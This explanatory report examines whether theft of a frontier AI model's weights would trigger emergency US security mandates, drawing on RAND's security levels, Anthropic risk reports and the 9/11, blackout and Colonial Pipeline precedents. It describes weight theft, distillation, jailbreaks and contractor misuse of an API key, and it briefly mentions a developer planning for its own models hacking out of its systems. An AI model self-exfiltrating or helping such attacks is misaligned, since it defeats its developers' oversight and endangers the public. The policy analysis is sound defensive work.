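# Would the theft of a major AI model's weights lead to emergency security rules for AI developers?

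## What weight theft is and what an emergency mandate would be

In the United States, binding security rules for an industry have often followed a crisis. New federal requirements came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the blackout of 2003 and the 2021 ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line. The same could happen to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If someone stole a leading model, the government could order the whole industry to tighten its security within weeks. The likelihood of such an order depends first on what a thief would be taking and how well the companies guard it.

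### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model becomes good at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The model's architecture, which is a far smaller piece of information, specifies how the model uses the weights to process text. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can run the model and train it further to change how it behaves.

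The standard reference on guarding weights is a 2024 study by the US research institute RAND, based on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, the information security industry and AI companies. It focuses on the weights because the data, algorithmic improvements and computing time that make a model expensive to build all go into producing them. It cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one specialised chip running for a year) and $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models and prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes theft attractive, because a thief pays only the running costs.

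Weights are also easier to guard than the rest of a model. Many staff need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. Much training data comes from public sources. But the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. Their size gives some protection if the developer limits how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte file crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If the network caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 44 hours, so someone may notice it before it finishes.

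RAND's researchers named only two things a thief still needs: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Serving millions of customers takes a large stock of chips, but a small team of hackers or weapons researchers could use far fewer. Beyond that minimum, the thief has to write or obtain software that spreads a multi-terabyte model over many chips, and software that lets the model browse, run code and use other tools. A rival AI company or a major intelligence service has the engineers for this, while a criminal gang might have to hire them or sell the file to somebody who has them. The stolen weights also lose value over time as the developer trains better models.

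A thief who steals a model's weights does not get most of its safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, gives an example. Anthropic sells a model called Fable 5 to the general public and restricts another, Mythos 5, to invited users because of its skill at hacking. The two have identical weights, but the public version has a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor traffic and block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

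Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of its developer's control, by outsiders or insiders. The developer keeps its own copy and its service carries on as before, so a theft can go unnoticed, unlike a pipeline shutdown. It also can't be reliably undone. By early 2024, RAND's researchers had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day had leaked irreversibly. They excluded models that developers publish on purpose, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

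### Distillation, unauthorised use and jailbreaks

People use "stealing a model" for several different acts, and a rule that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities without obtaining the weights. The developer needs accounts with access to that model and must ask it a great many questions. Anthropic has named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). In its August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful when the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and these measurably improve a model at coding, hacking or biology. The company's main defence is to paraphrase the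 reasoning that users can see, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, though Anthropic calls this defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. Securing the servers that hold the weights would not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the model as a customer.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model means running the model on the developer's machines without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software call a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer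 can end this kind of intrusion by cancelling the key, but has no equivalent step once a copy of the weights is on someone else's computers.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. It doesn't give the attacker the weights, and the developer can watch for it and patch it. In its May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described one set of measures against universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden answers, and another to protect the weights from attackers without state backing. Someone who has the weights hardly needs jailbreaks, since they can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

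According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation to increase the incentive to steal weights, because they make it harder to misuse its models through ordinary access.

### The RAND scale

RAND's researchers also drew up the scale now used in most discussions of weight security. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it can probably stop.

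| Level | Attacker that the protection can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who work opportunistically, with moderate effort or without a particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
| SL4 | The standard operations of leading state hacking and intelligence organisations |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations |

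To build the scale, the researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then listed the routes an attacker might use to reach the weights. They included a route if they found a real-world attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Finally, they asked the experts how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. The scores are rounded averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a company "just below SL3" may differ little from one that just reaches it.

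### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*; EconoTimes 2026: *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*). Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has since examined both companies' security practices and told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

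Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That objection has some merit, because outside reviewers cannot test most of the controls that matter and could err in either direction. But it concerns the exact rating, and Anthropic had already largely conceded that a capable state could take the weights.

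The concession goes back to at least February 2026. In that month's risk report, Anthropic wrote that its protections aim to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It placed out of scope "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers with capabilities such as novel chains of zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker). Stopping these two groups, it wrote, would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. In the August report, Anthropic again left both groups out of scope and added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets that standard.

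Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines that group broadly, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still miss SL3, which would fit the newspaper's "just below". *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that staff at cloud providers such as Amazon and Google are among the attackers Anthropic had promised to withstand, and that its exemption for highly sophisticated attackers probably does not cover them.

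Both of the year's risk reports list ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, a second employee's approval for access, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and a rule that only approved software may run on staff machines. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten in the August version without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the controls are. The company also said protecting the weights is likely to get harder because it keeps adding computing sites at providers whose security varies in maturity, and because models are improving faster than defences.

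Anthropic had already tightened its security before the December ratings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes work that began in April, after the company concluded that its Mythos model was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It now also plans for the possibility that its own models could hack their way out of its systems, or that someone could use a model to attack those systems.

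Less is public about OpenAI. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that people in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September. This is evidence that ChatGPT had a real security hole and that there is a process for finding such holes, but breaking into a chatbot service falls well short of copying the model's weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, both companies have been fighting state espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

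*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the main steps Rosen listed for stronger protection could all slow the building of new models: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. A company that takes these steps alone may fall behind rivals that do not, which is the usual argument for a rule that binds everyone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen asked the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies, a milder step.

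### What counts as an emergency security mandate

An emergency security mandate is a binding order or rule that the government issues quickly after an incident, outside the normal process, to make companies adopt security measures. Neuberger's "required" is broader, since it could also mean an ordinary law passed after years of hearings. Normally a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version, which can take years. Some agencies can skip those steps. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, can issue a security directive, a binding order that takes effect without public comment, because it has standing authority, a legal power that existed before the crisis.

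Several other government and company actions can follow a theft, or come before one, and look similar from a distance.

A voluntary framework is a developer's own promise. Such promises are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies. But a company can rewrite its own promise. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific required controls, and the company later dropped that approach as "overly rigid". The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants to be required of everyone. Anthropic is in effect asking for a rule stricter than its own practice. Its recommendations for the whole industry include protection against insiders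 up to and including the chief executive, and they refer to RAND's SL4.

A purchasing condition binds a company only as a supplier. The government buys a model only if the seller protects it in a certain way, and a seller that dislikes the terms can give up the contract. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's models for national security customers ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks. Terms like these can make one product very secure while the company's commercial models, which have their own weights, run on ordinary infrastructure.

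The Commerce Department can restrict a company's exports by sending it an is-informed letter, a private notice that it needs a licence to export a named item or to supply a named recipient. The letter binds at once, as an emergency mandate would, but it governs only whom the company may lawfully supply and does not address theft. A sanction on the thief, such as freezing assets or blacklisting a foreign company that runs the stolen model, may deter the next theft but imposes no obligations on the victim or its competitors.

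One order can combine these types. If the Commerce Department granted export licences only to developers that reached SL4, the export rule would also be a security mandate for every company that wanted to export. An order counts as a security mandate if it obliges developers to change how they guard their weights.

### The argument in four premises

The case that a weight theft would lead to emergency rules rests on four claims. The first three are about whether a mandate would come, and the last is about whether it would help.

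1. **Crises produce mandates.** A sudden, visible, harmful event pushes a problem up the political agenda (political scientists call it a focusing event), and binding security rules follow that would not have come otherwise, or would have come much later. The claim has to survive the crises after which no rule appeared as well as the famous ones after which it did.

2. **A weight theft would be a crisis of that kind.** Somebody has to detect the theft, the public or at least the government has to learn of it, and the harm has to be plain enough to act on. None of this is certain when nothing stops working and the thief may be an intelligence service with every reason to keep quiet. The model's lead over freely available ones matters too. The author of ai.rud.is considers open models such as GLM 5.3 already as capable as Mythos 5, and if he is right, a theft of Mythos 5 would change little.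 Against that, US officials disclosed in December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption, and a state that stole such findings, or a model able to repeat them, could in theory read large amounts of secret data.

3. **The government has powers it could use at once.** A pipeline operator already answered to the TSA when the Colonial attack came. For AI developers, some agency would need standing authority that reaches the security of weights, as distinct from exports or government contracts. Otherwise Congress would have to pass a law while the pressure lasted.

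4. **The resulting rules would fit the threat.** Officials writing in a hurry tend to reach for measures that companies can adopt quickly. If the thief was a capable state, the rules would have to bring developers to SL4 or SL5, well above where the December reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic. A mandate that merely brought every developer up to SL3 would be binding and fast, and would still leave the weights within reach of the kind of attacker that had just taken them.

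## How three crises led to binding security rules

The attacks of September 2001, the 2003 blackout and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown all led to binding rules, but at very different speeds. Federal regulators imposed the first cybersecurity duties on pipeline operators three weeks after the attack on Colonial, but took more than four years after the blackout to impose such duties on electric utilities. Many other serious breaches have led to no rule, so these three cases can show how a crisis leads to binding rules but not how often it does.

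### September 2001 and the power to skip public comment

The hijackers of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people with four airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already regulated airline security, so it could act within hours. It grounded civilian flights that morning, and when it let airlines fly again on 13 September, it required them to end kerbside check-in and ban all knives from their aircraft.

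Bigger changes needed a statute, because airlines were still responsible for screening passengers and mostly hired contractors to do it. The Senate passed a bill on 11 October and the House passed a different one on 1 November. The House version would have put uniformed federal agents in charge of all screeners but let contractors employ the checkpoint staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*. The two chambers agreed on a common text on 16 November. The House vote was 410 to 9, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 444* (2001). President George W. Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks.

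In *Remarks on Signing the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, Bush (2001) described the September 11 attacks as "a call to action" and said Congress had responded. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 107-293*, on a later aviation bill, also credits the attacks with the act's passage. Politicians often present laws as responses to recent events, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. The timing is better evidence, because years of warnings about weak airport screening had led to only modest changes, but within ten weeks of the attacks Congress created a new federal agency to take over screening.

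Congress placed that agency, the TSA, in the Department of Transportation, gave it three months to take over civil aviation security, and made it responsible for security in "all modes of transportation", a phrase that became important twenty years later. The act also told the FAA to order stronger, locked cockpit doors as soon as possible, without the usual rulemaking procedure. But the FAA gave airlines until April 2003, 19 months after the attacks, to install the reinforced doors, because manufacturers had to design them and mechanics had to fit them to thousands of aircraft.

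The most useful part of the act in later crises was a short paragraph on emergency procedures, now 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2). If the head of the TSA decides that transportation security requires a rule or directive immediately, he or she must issue it without public notice, a comment period or approval from the cabinet secretary who oversees the agency. The paragraph overrides any other law or executive order, including orders that require agencies to weigh costs against benefits. It applies even if no attack has happened and the president has not declared an emergency. Its one firm limit is that the rule or directive must protect transportation.

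Congress did add a check. The Transportation Security Oversight Board must ratify or disapprove each emergency directive within 30 days. Under the 2001 text, a directive stayed in force unless the board disapproved it or the TSA withdrew it. Since a 2002 change, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration*, a directive lapses after 90 days if the board has not ratified it. The U.S. Code gives the board seven members: the secretaries of homeland security, transportation, defence and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and someone the president picks to represent the National Security Council. All but the last can send a designee. Every seat therefore belongs to the executive branch, and the board must close its meetings when members discuss classified information. The board can block a directive if the TSA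 chief has misjudged a threat, but it gives companies no hearing.

The board's approval is not always necessary. For airports and airlines the TSA has a separate regulatory power, which it used for an emergency cybersecurity measure in 2023. That measure did not need the board's ratification, as DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* explains. (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, which took over the TSA after Congress created it in 2002.)

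The attacks also led, more slowly, to rules for ports and chemical plants. Bush signed the Maritime Transportation Security Act on 25 November 2002, and the security plans it required of ports and ships took effect on 1 July 2004. The act also served as the legal basis for a Coast Guard rule on cybersecurity that took effect on 16 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes that rule as the first enforceable federal framework of its kind for the maritime sector. The rule covers only ships and facilities already subject to the 2002 act, whose owners have until July 2027 to name a cybersecurity officer and submit a plan.

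In an October 2006 spending bill, Congress gave DHS temporary power to regulate security at chemical plants. The department's rules took effect in June 2007, nearly six years after the September 11 attacks, and Congress had to keep renewing the power. In July 2023 the House voted by a huge margin to extend it again, but a senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the power lapsed. DHS could no longer enforce the rules, although neither a court nor a majority in Congress had rejected them.

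### The 2003 blackout and a law about reliability

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity, some for as long as four days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 2 p.m. the alarm software in its control room failed, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall, and each line shut off. Their load moved to other lines, which overloaded and shut off too. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread across the region within minutes.

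The two governments set up a joint task force, which published its final report in April 2004. The task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network, its operators' failure to see that the network was deteriorating, the untrimmed trees, and inadequate help from the organisations responsible for overseeing the regional grid. A separate working group looked for sabotage, including hacking, and found no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to the outage.

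All the same, 13 of the task force's 46 recommendations dealt with physical and cyber security. The failed alarm software had shown how heavily the grid relied on computers, and much of the work on a security standard was already under way. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard in the month of the blackout. But compliance with NERC's standards was voluntary, and the task force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them.

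Only Congress could do that, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity sales, had no general authority to set or enforce reliability standards. NERC had been asking for legislation since before the blackout. But the reliability provisions were part of a very large energy bill, which a Senate filibuster stopped in November 2003, largely because of unrelated disputes, including one over legal protection for makers of a petrol additive. Bush signed a later version, the Energy Policy Act, on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

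That law covered cybersecurity through its definitions. The act lets FERC certify an independent organisation to write reliability standards, which become binding once FERC approves them. A standard has to provide for "reliable operation" of the grid, meaning that a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", will not cause cascading failures. By including that phrase, Congress made hacking one of the disturbances that mandatory standards could address, without needing a separate law on cyberattacks or an attack to justify one.

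Putting the rules in place took another two and a half years. FERC certified NERC as the standards organisation in July 2006, and NERC submitted eight cybersecurity standards the following month. The first general reliability standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007. FERC approved the cybersecurity standards in Order 706 on 18 January 2008, four years and five months after the blackout. The standards required utilities to identify their critical computer systems, control physical and electronic access to them, check and train staff, report incidents and plan for recovery. Some compliance deadlines fell as late as 2010. FERC also told NERC to remove wording that let a utility use "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply, because utilities could have used it to excuse weak security.

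The blackout therefore supports the first premise less than people sometimes assume. It helped pass a reform that the industry already wanted, and the reform covered cybersecurity because people who knew the subject got a phrase into the text. But it also shows that a crisis can lead to rules about a problem that didn't cause it. A law about some other AI problem could likewise include rules on protecting model weights, even without a theft.

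NERC's standards have since become a model for other industries. H.R. 2594, a bill in Congress, would create a similar industry-led standards body for water utilities, according to *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026), a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. A competing bill would give the power directly to the Environmental Protection Agency.

### Colonial Pipeline and the 2021 directives

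Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States. On 7 May 2021 its staff discovered ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, on the company's business computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial found no sign that the hackers had reached the separate systems that run pumps and valves, but it shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to them. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the line on 12 May. According to the Congressional Research Service, the week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of pipeline sped up federal regulation at several agencies.

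The public pressure came from Colonial's precautionary shutdown of its pipeline as well as from the attack. Nobody would have queued for petrol if the hackers had quietly copied the company's files and left. A theft of model weights would be closer to that kind of quiet copying, unless the developer took its service offline while it searched for the intruder.

The TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 26 May, 19 days after the company discovered the ransomware, and it took effect on 28 May. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), an official notice about the second directive, states that the first was a response to the attack. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) gave operators these duties:

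- Report cybersecurity incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, within 12 hours of identifying them.
- Name a cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate within seven days. The coordinator had to be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance, and reachable at any hour.
- Compare the company's practices with the TSA's existing guidelines and, within 30 days, report any gaps, the planned fixes and a timetable.

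The broad definition of an incident covered events that could "potentially" jeopardise a computer system, and unauthorised access could include an employee's use of a shared password. Under a similar definition, Anthropic would have had to report within 12 hours that contractors had misused one of its API keys in April 2026, even though nobody took any weights.

The first directive did little to keep hackers out, because it required operators to list their weaknesses but set no fixed deadline for repairing them. Announcing the directive on 27 May, DHS (2021) said the TSA was considering further mandatory measures. The TSA imposed these in a second directive, issued on 19 July and effective a week later, 80 days after Colonial found the ransomware. Operators now had to adopt specified protective measures, prepare a plan for keeping fuel moving during an attack, and have an outside party review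 the design of their defences every year. In July 2022, the TSA rewrote this directive to focus on results instead of prescribed methods (TSA, 2022).

Both directives were binding before the oversight board ratified them. The board ratified the first on 3 July, 38 days after the TSA issued it. This was later than the 30 days the law allows, but well before the directive would have lapsed at 90 days. For the second, the chairman called an in-person meeting on 4 August, where the members were unanimous, and the board ratified the whole text on 17 August. Companies could email comments, but a comment did not postpone any deadline. An operator that could not carry out one of the first directive's measures had to tell the TSA immediately and could propose an alternative.

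The TSA's response to earlier intrusions is good evidence that the shutdown led to the binding rules. Chinese state hackers broke into US gas pipeline networks between 2011 and 2013, and DHS lists a recent alert on that campaign among those behind the second directive's measures. The TSA had the same legal power during those years and afterwards, but it relied on voluntary guidelines until 2021, when a criminal gang's attack caused a fuel shortage. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency did not even track whether companies adopted the guidelines.

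The original two directives were each due to expire after a year, but the TSA has kept renewing them long after the emergency ended. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* records the board's approval of the 2024 renewals, and the TSA's list of directives shows further pipeline renewals dated 3 May 2025. In January 2026 the TSA was seeking approval to continue collecting information under the second directive, according to its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*. The TSA has also extended the approach to railways. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, counts five directives across pipelines, freight rail and passenger rail. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty, apparently because it includes each new version separately.

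Two railway trade associations, ASLRRA and AAR (2024), have objected to this use of an emergency power. They argued in a court brief that the TSA must point to "something specific" before it skips public comment, and that it had named no discrete emergency for the railways. The wording of the law favours the TSA, because the power depends on what the agency's head determines and the law mentions an emergency only in a heading. The railways' argument is more persuasive for directives that an agency renews year after year, because the agency has had ample time to ask for comments. It would be weak against the first pipeline directive, which the TSA issued in response to a particular attack.

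The TSA has tried to replace the directives with a permanent rule. It asked for early public input in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, on 7 November 2024, presenting it as a continuation of its work with the industry (TSA, 2024). The rule would cover about 293 companies and public operators, 115 of them in pipelines, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Most would need a TSA-approved cyber risk management programme with a yearly evaluation, and they would have 24 hours to report an incident, twice as long as the first directive allowed.

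The comment period closed on 5 February 2025, and the rule was still not final in June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three TSA rules for the fiscal year that ended in September, and this rule is not among them. Across the department, the document lists 24 planned deregulatory actions and no new regulatory actions of the kind restricted by President Trump's order on deregulation. The temporary directives still apply in the meantime. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a July 2026 GAO review still counted the TSA's pipeline directive among current federal cybersecurity rules.

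### Why some rules took weeks and others years

The table shows the time from each crisis to the main legal steps that followed. The dates are when duties took effect, except for the 2001 act (date signed) and Order 706 (date approved).

| Crisis | Step | Date | Time since the crisis | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | FAA restrictions as flights resume | 13 September 2001 | 2 days | Existing FAA powers |
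| | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 November 2001 | 69 days | New statute |
| | Port and ship security plans | 1 July 2004 | 2 years 9 months | New statute (2002) |
| | Chemical plant rules | 8 June 2007 | 5 years 9 months | New statute (2006) |
| Blackout of 14 August 2003 | First mandatory reliability standards | 18 June 2007 | 3 years 10 months | New statute (2005) |
| | Order 706 on cybersecurity | 18 January 2008 | 4 years 5 months | New statute (2005) |
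| Colonial attack, 7 May 2021 | First pipeline directive | 28 May 2021 | 21 days | TSA emergency power (2001) |
| | Second pipeline directive | 26 July 2021 | 80 days | TSA emergency power (2001) |
| | Permanent pipeline rule | Not final in June 2026 | More than 5 years | TSA's ordinary rulemaking power |
| | National incident-reporting rule | Not final in September 2026 | More than 5 years | New statute (2022) |

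The last row shows another result of the Colonial attack, reached by a different legal route. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which told CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, but it missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 28 September 2026 that the rule was expected to move forward soon but that important details remained uncertain. The TSA had required critical pipeline operators to start reporting incidents in May 2021, three weeks after the attack. CISA's rule has taken more than four years since Congress ordered it, partly because it covers thousands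 of times as many organisations.

The TSA could move quickly in 2021 because officials and legislators had already done much of the work. Its emergency power dated from November 2001. A 2007 law implementing the 9/11 Commission's recommendations had told the TSA to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators, so the agency already knew which companies were most critical. It had published pipeline guidelines in 2018 and updated them in April 2021, a month before the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the first directive told operators to compare their practices with the guidelines' cybersecurity section. CISA already had an online system for receiving incident reports. An agency with the same emergency power but no list of companies and no draft standard could still have issued an order within three weeks, but it would probably have been vaguer.

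The directives were quick because the emergency paragraph of the law let the TSA skip notice and comment. The agency's permanent pipeline rule rests on the same section of that law, but after more than five years it is still a proposal, so legal authority alone does not explain the speed either. The directives' success may even have slowed the permanent rule, since officials have less reason to hurry when a temporary measure already achieves most of what the rule would.

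Congress can pass a statute quickly, as it did in 2001, but the attacks that September had killed thousands of people and stopped air travel across the country, and opposition in Congress had nearly vanished. Neither the blackout nor the fuel shortage had a comparable effect. After the blackout, Congress took two years to pass a reform that already had industry support, and after Colonial, it took ten months to order a reporting rule that remains unfinished. Expecting Congress to respond to a weight theft within weeks therefore means assuming a shock closer to the September 2001 attacks than to the Colonial fuel shortage.

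A later attack on the electricity grid fits the same pattern. In April 2013 gunmen fired on transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Grid operators rerouted power and prevented a major blackout, and the attack drew little national attention until newspapers covered it in early 2014. FERC already had the power to act under the 2005 act, but it waited almost 11 months, until the publicity came, to use it. On 7 March 2014 it ordered NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days, and it approved the standard that November. The process took less than nine months, compared with more than four years for the first cybersecurity standards. Revisions have been slower. FERC approved the latest one on 10 September 2026 with a deadline of 1 October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026).

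## Serious breaches that produced no binding rule

The crises of 2001, 2003 and 2021 are well known partly because rules followed them. A fairer way to test the first premise is to choose breaches that were considered grave when they happened, then look at what the government did next. Six US breaches since 2011 fit: the thefts from the security company RSA, the federal personnel office and the credit bureau Equifax, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, and the entry of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, into telephone networks. None led to an emergency security mandate that still binds the industry the hackers hit, though several led to weaker or slower measures.

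### Why some events change the law

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. He described three streams of activity. In one, problems compete for officials' attention. In another, specialists work out policies. The third is politics, meaning which party governs, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public wants. The law can change when advocates join all three streams, which they can do only for a short time. A disaster mainly affects the first stream, by drawing officials' attention to a problem. It doesn't supply a workable proposal or a majority that wants one.

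Thomas Birkland later made Kingdon's loose idea precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives his 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of harm to come, and concentrated on a place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have any effect. Many disasters have none, and a single event seldom opens a policy window by itself. School shootings get enormous attention but rarely change the law, because opposing groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

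Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents for his book *After Disaster*. His lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005), which compares earthquakes with hurricanes, lists 16 laws, programmes and studies that he traced to earthquakes, most of them in California. Five followed the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. In Congress, witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. Witnesses on earthquakes did the same after a specific earthquake, but otherwise talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage.

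Birkland's main explanation is that seismologists and engineers formed a large professional community that kept pressing for better buildings between earthquakes. Hurricane specialists were fewer, and their remedies included unpopular limits on where people could build. His list is limited as evidence because it leaves out earthquakes that changed nothing and depends on his judgement about which event caused which law. The contrast is still useful because hurricanes also kill people and destroy towns, but that damage wasn't enough when few experts had a remedy ready.

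These findings, and the speed of the TSA's pipeline directives in 2021, suggest five conditions under which a breach is likely to produce a binding rule:

1. The public can see the harm.
2. Investigators trace the breach to weak security at the victim, so that a security rule looks like the remedy.
3. An agency already has the power to act.
4. Somebody has already written a draft, such as a set of voluntary guidelines.
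5. The rule would cover a small set of identifiable firms.

### Three thefts of data

RSA makes SecurID, a small device that generates one-time login codes. In March 2011 the company disclosed that hackers had stolen information about SecurID. They had gained access after an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. In June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer. RSA offered customers replacement devices, and its parent company set aside $66 million to cover the costs.

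The RSA breach is the closest of the six cases to weight theft. The thieves copied a secret that was valuable because they could use it elsewhere, and RSA's business continued. But RSA could make the stolen secrets worthless by issuing new devices, while an AI developer has no way to do the same to stolen weights. No federal agency regulated the security of such products, and no rule for their makers followed. Congress was debating a broader cybersecurity bill for critical infrastructure at the time. Its sponsors replaced mandatory standards with voluntary ones to win votes, but the bill still failed twice in the Senate in 2012.

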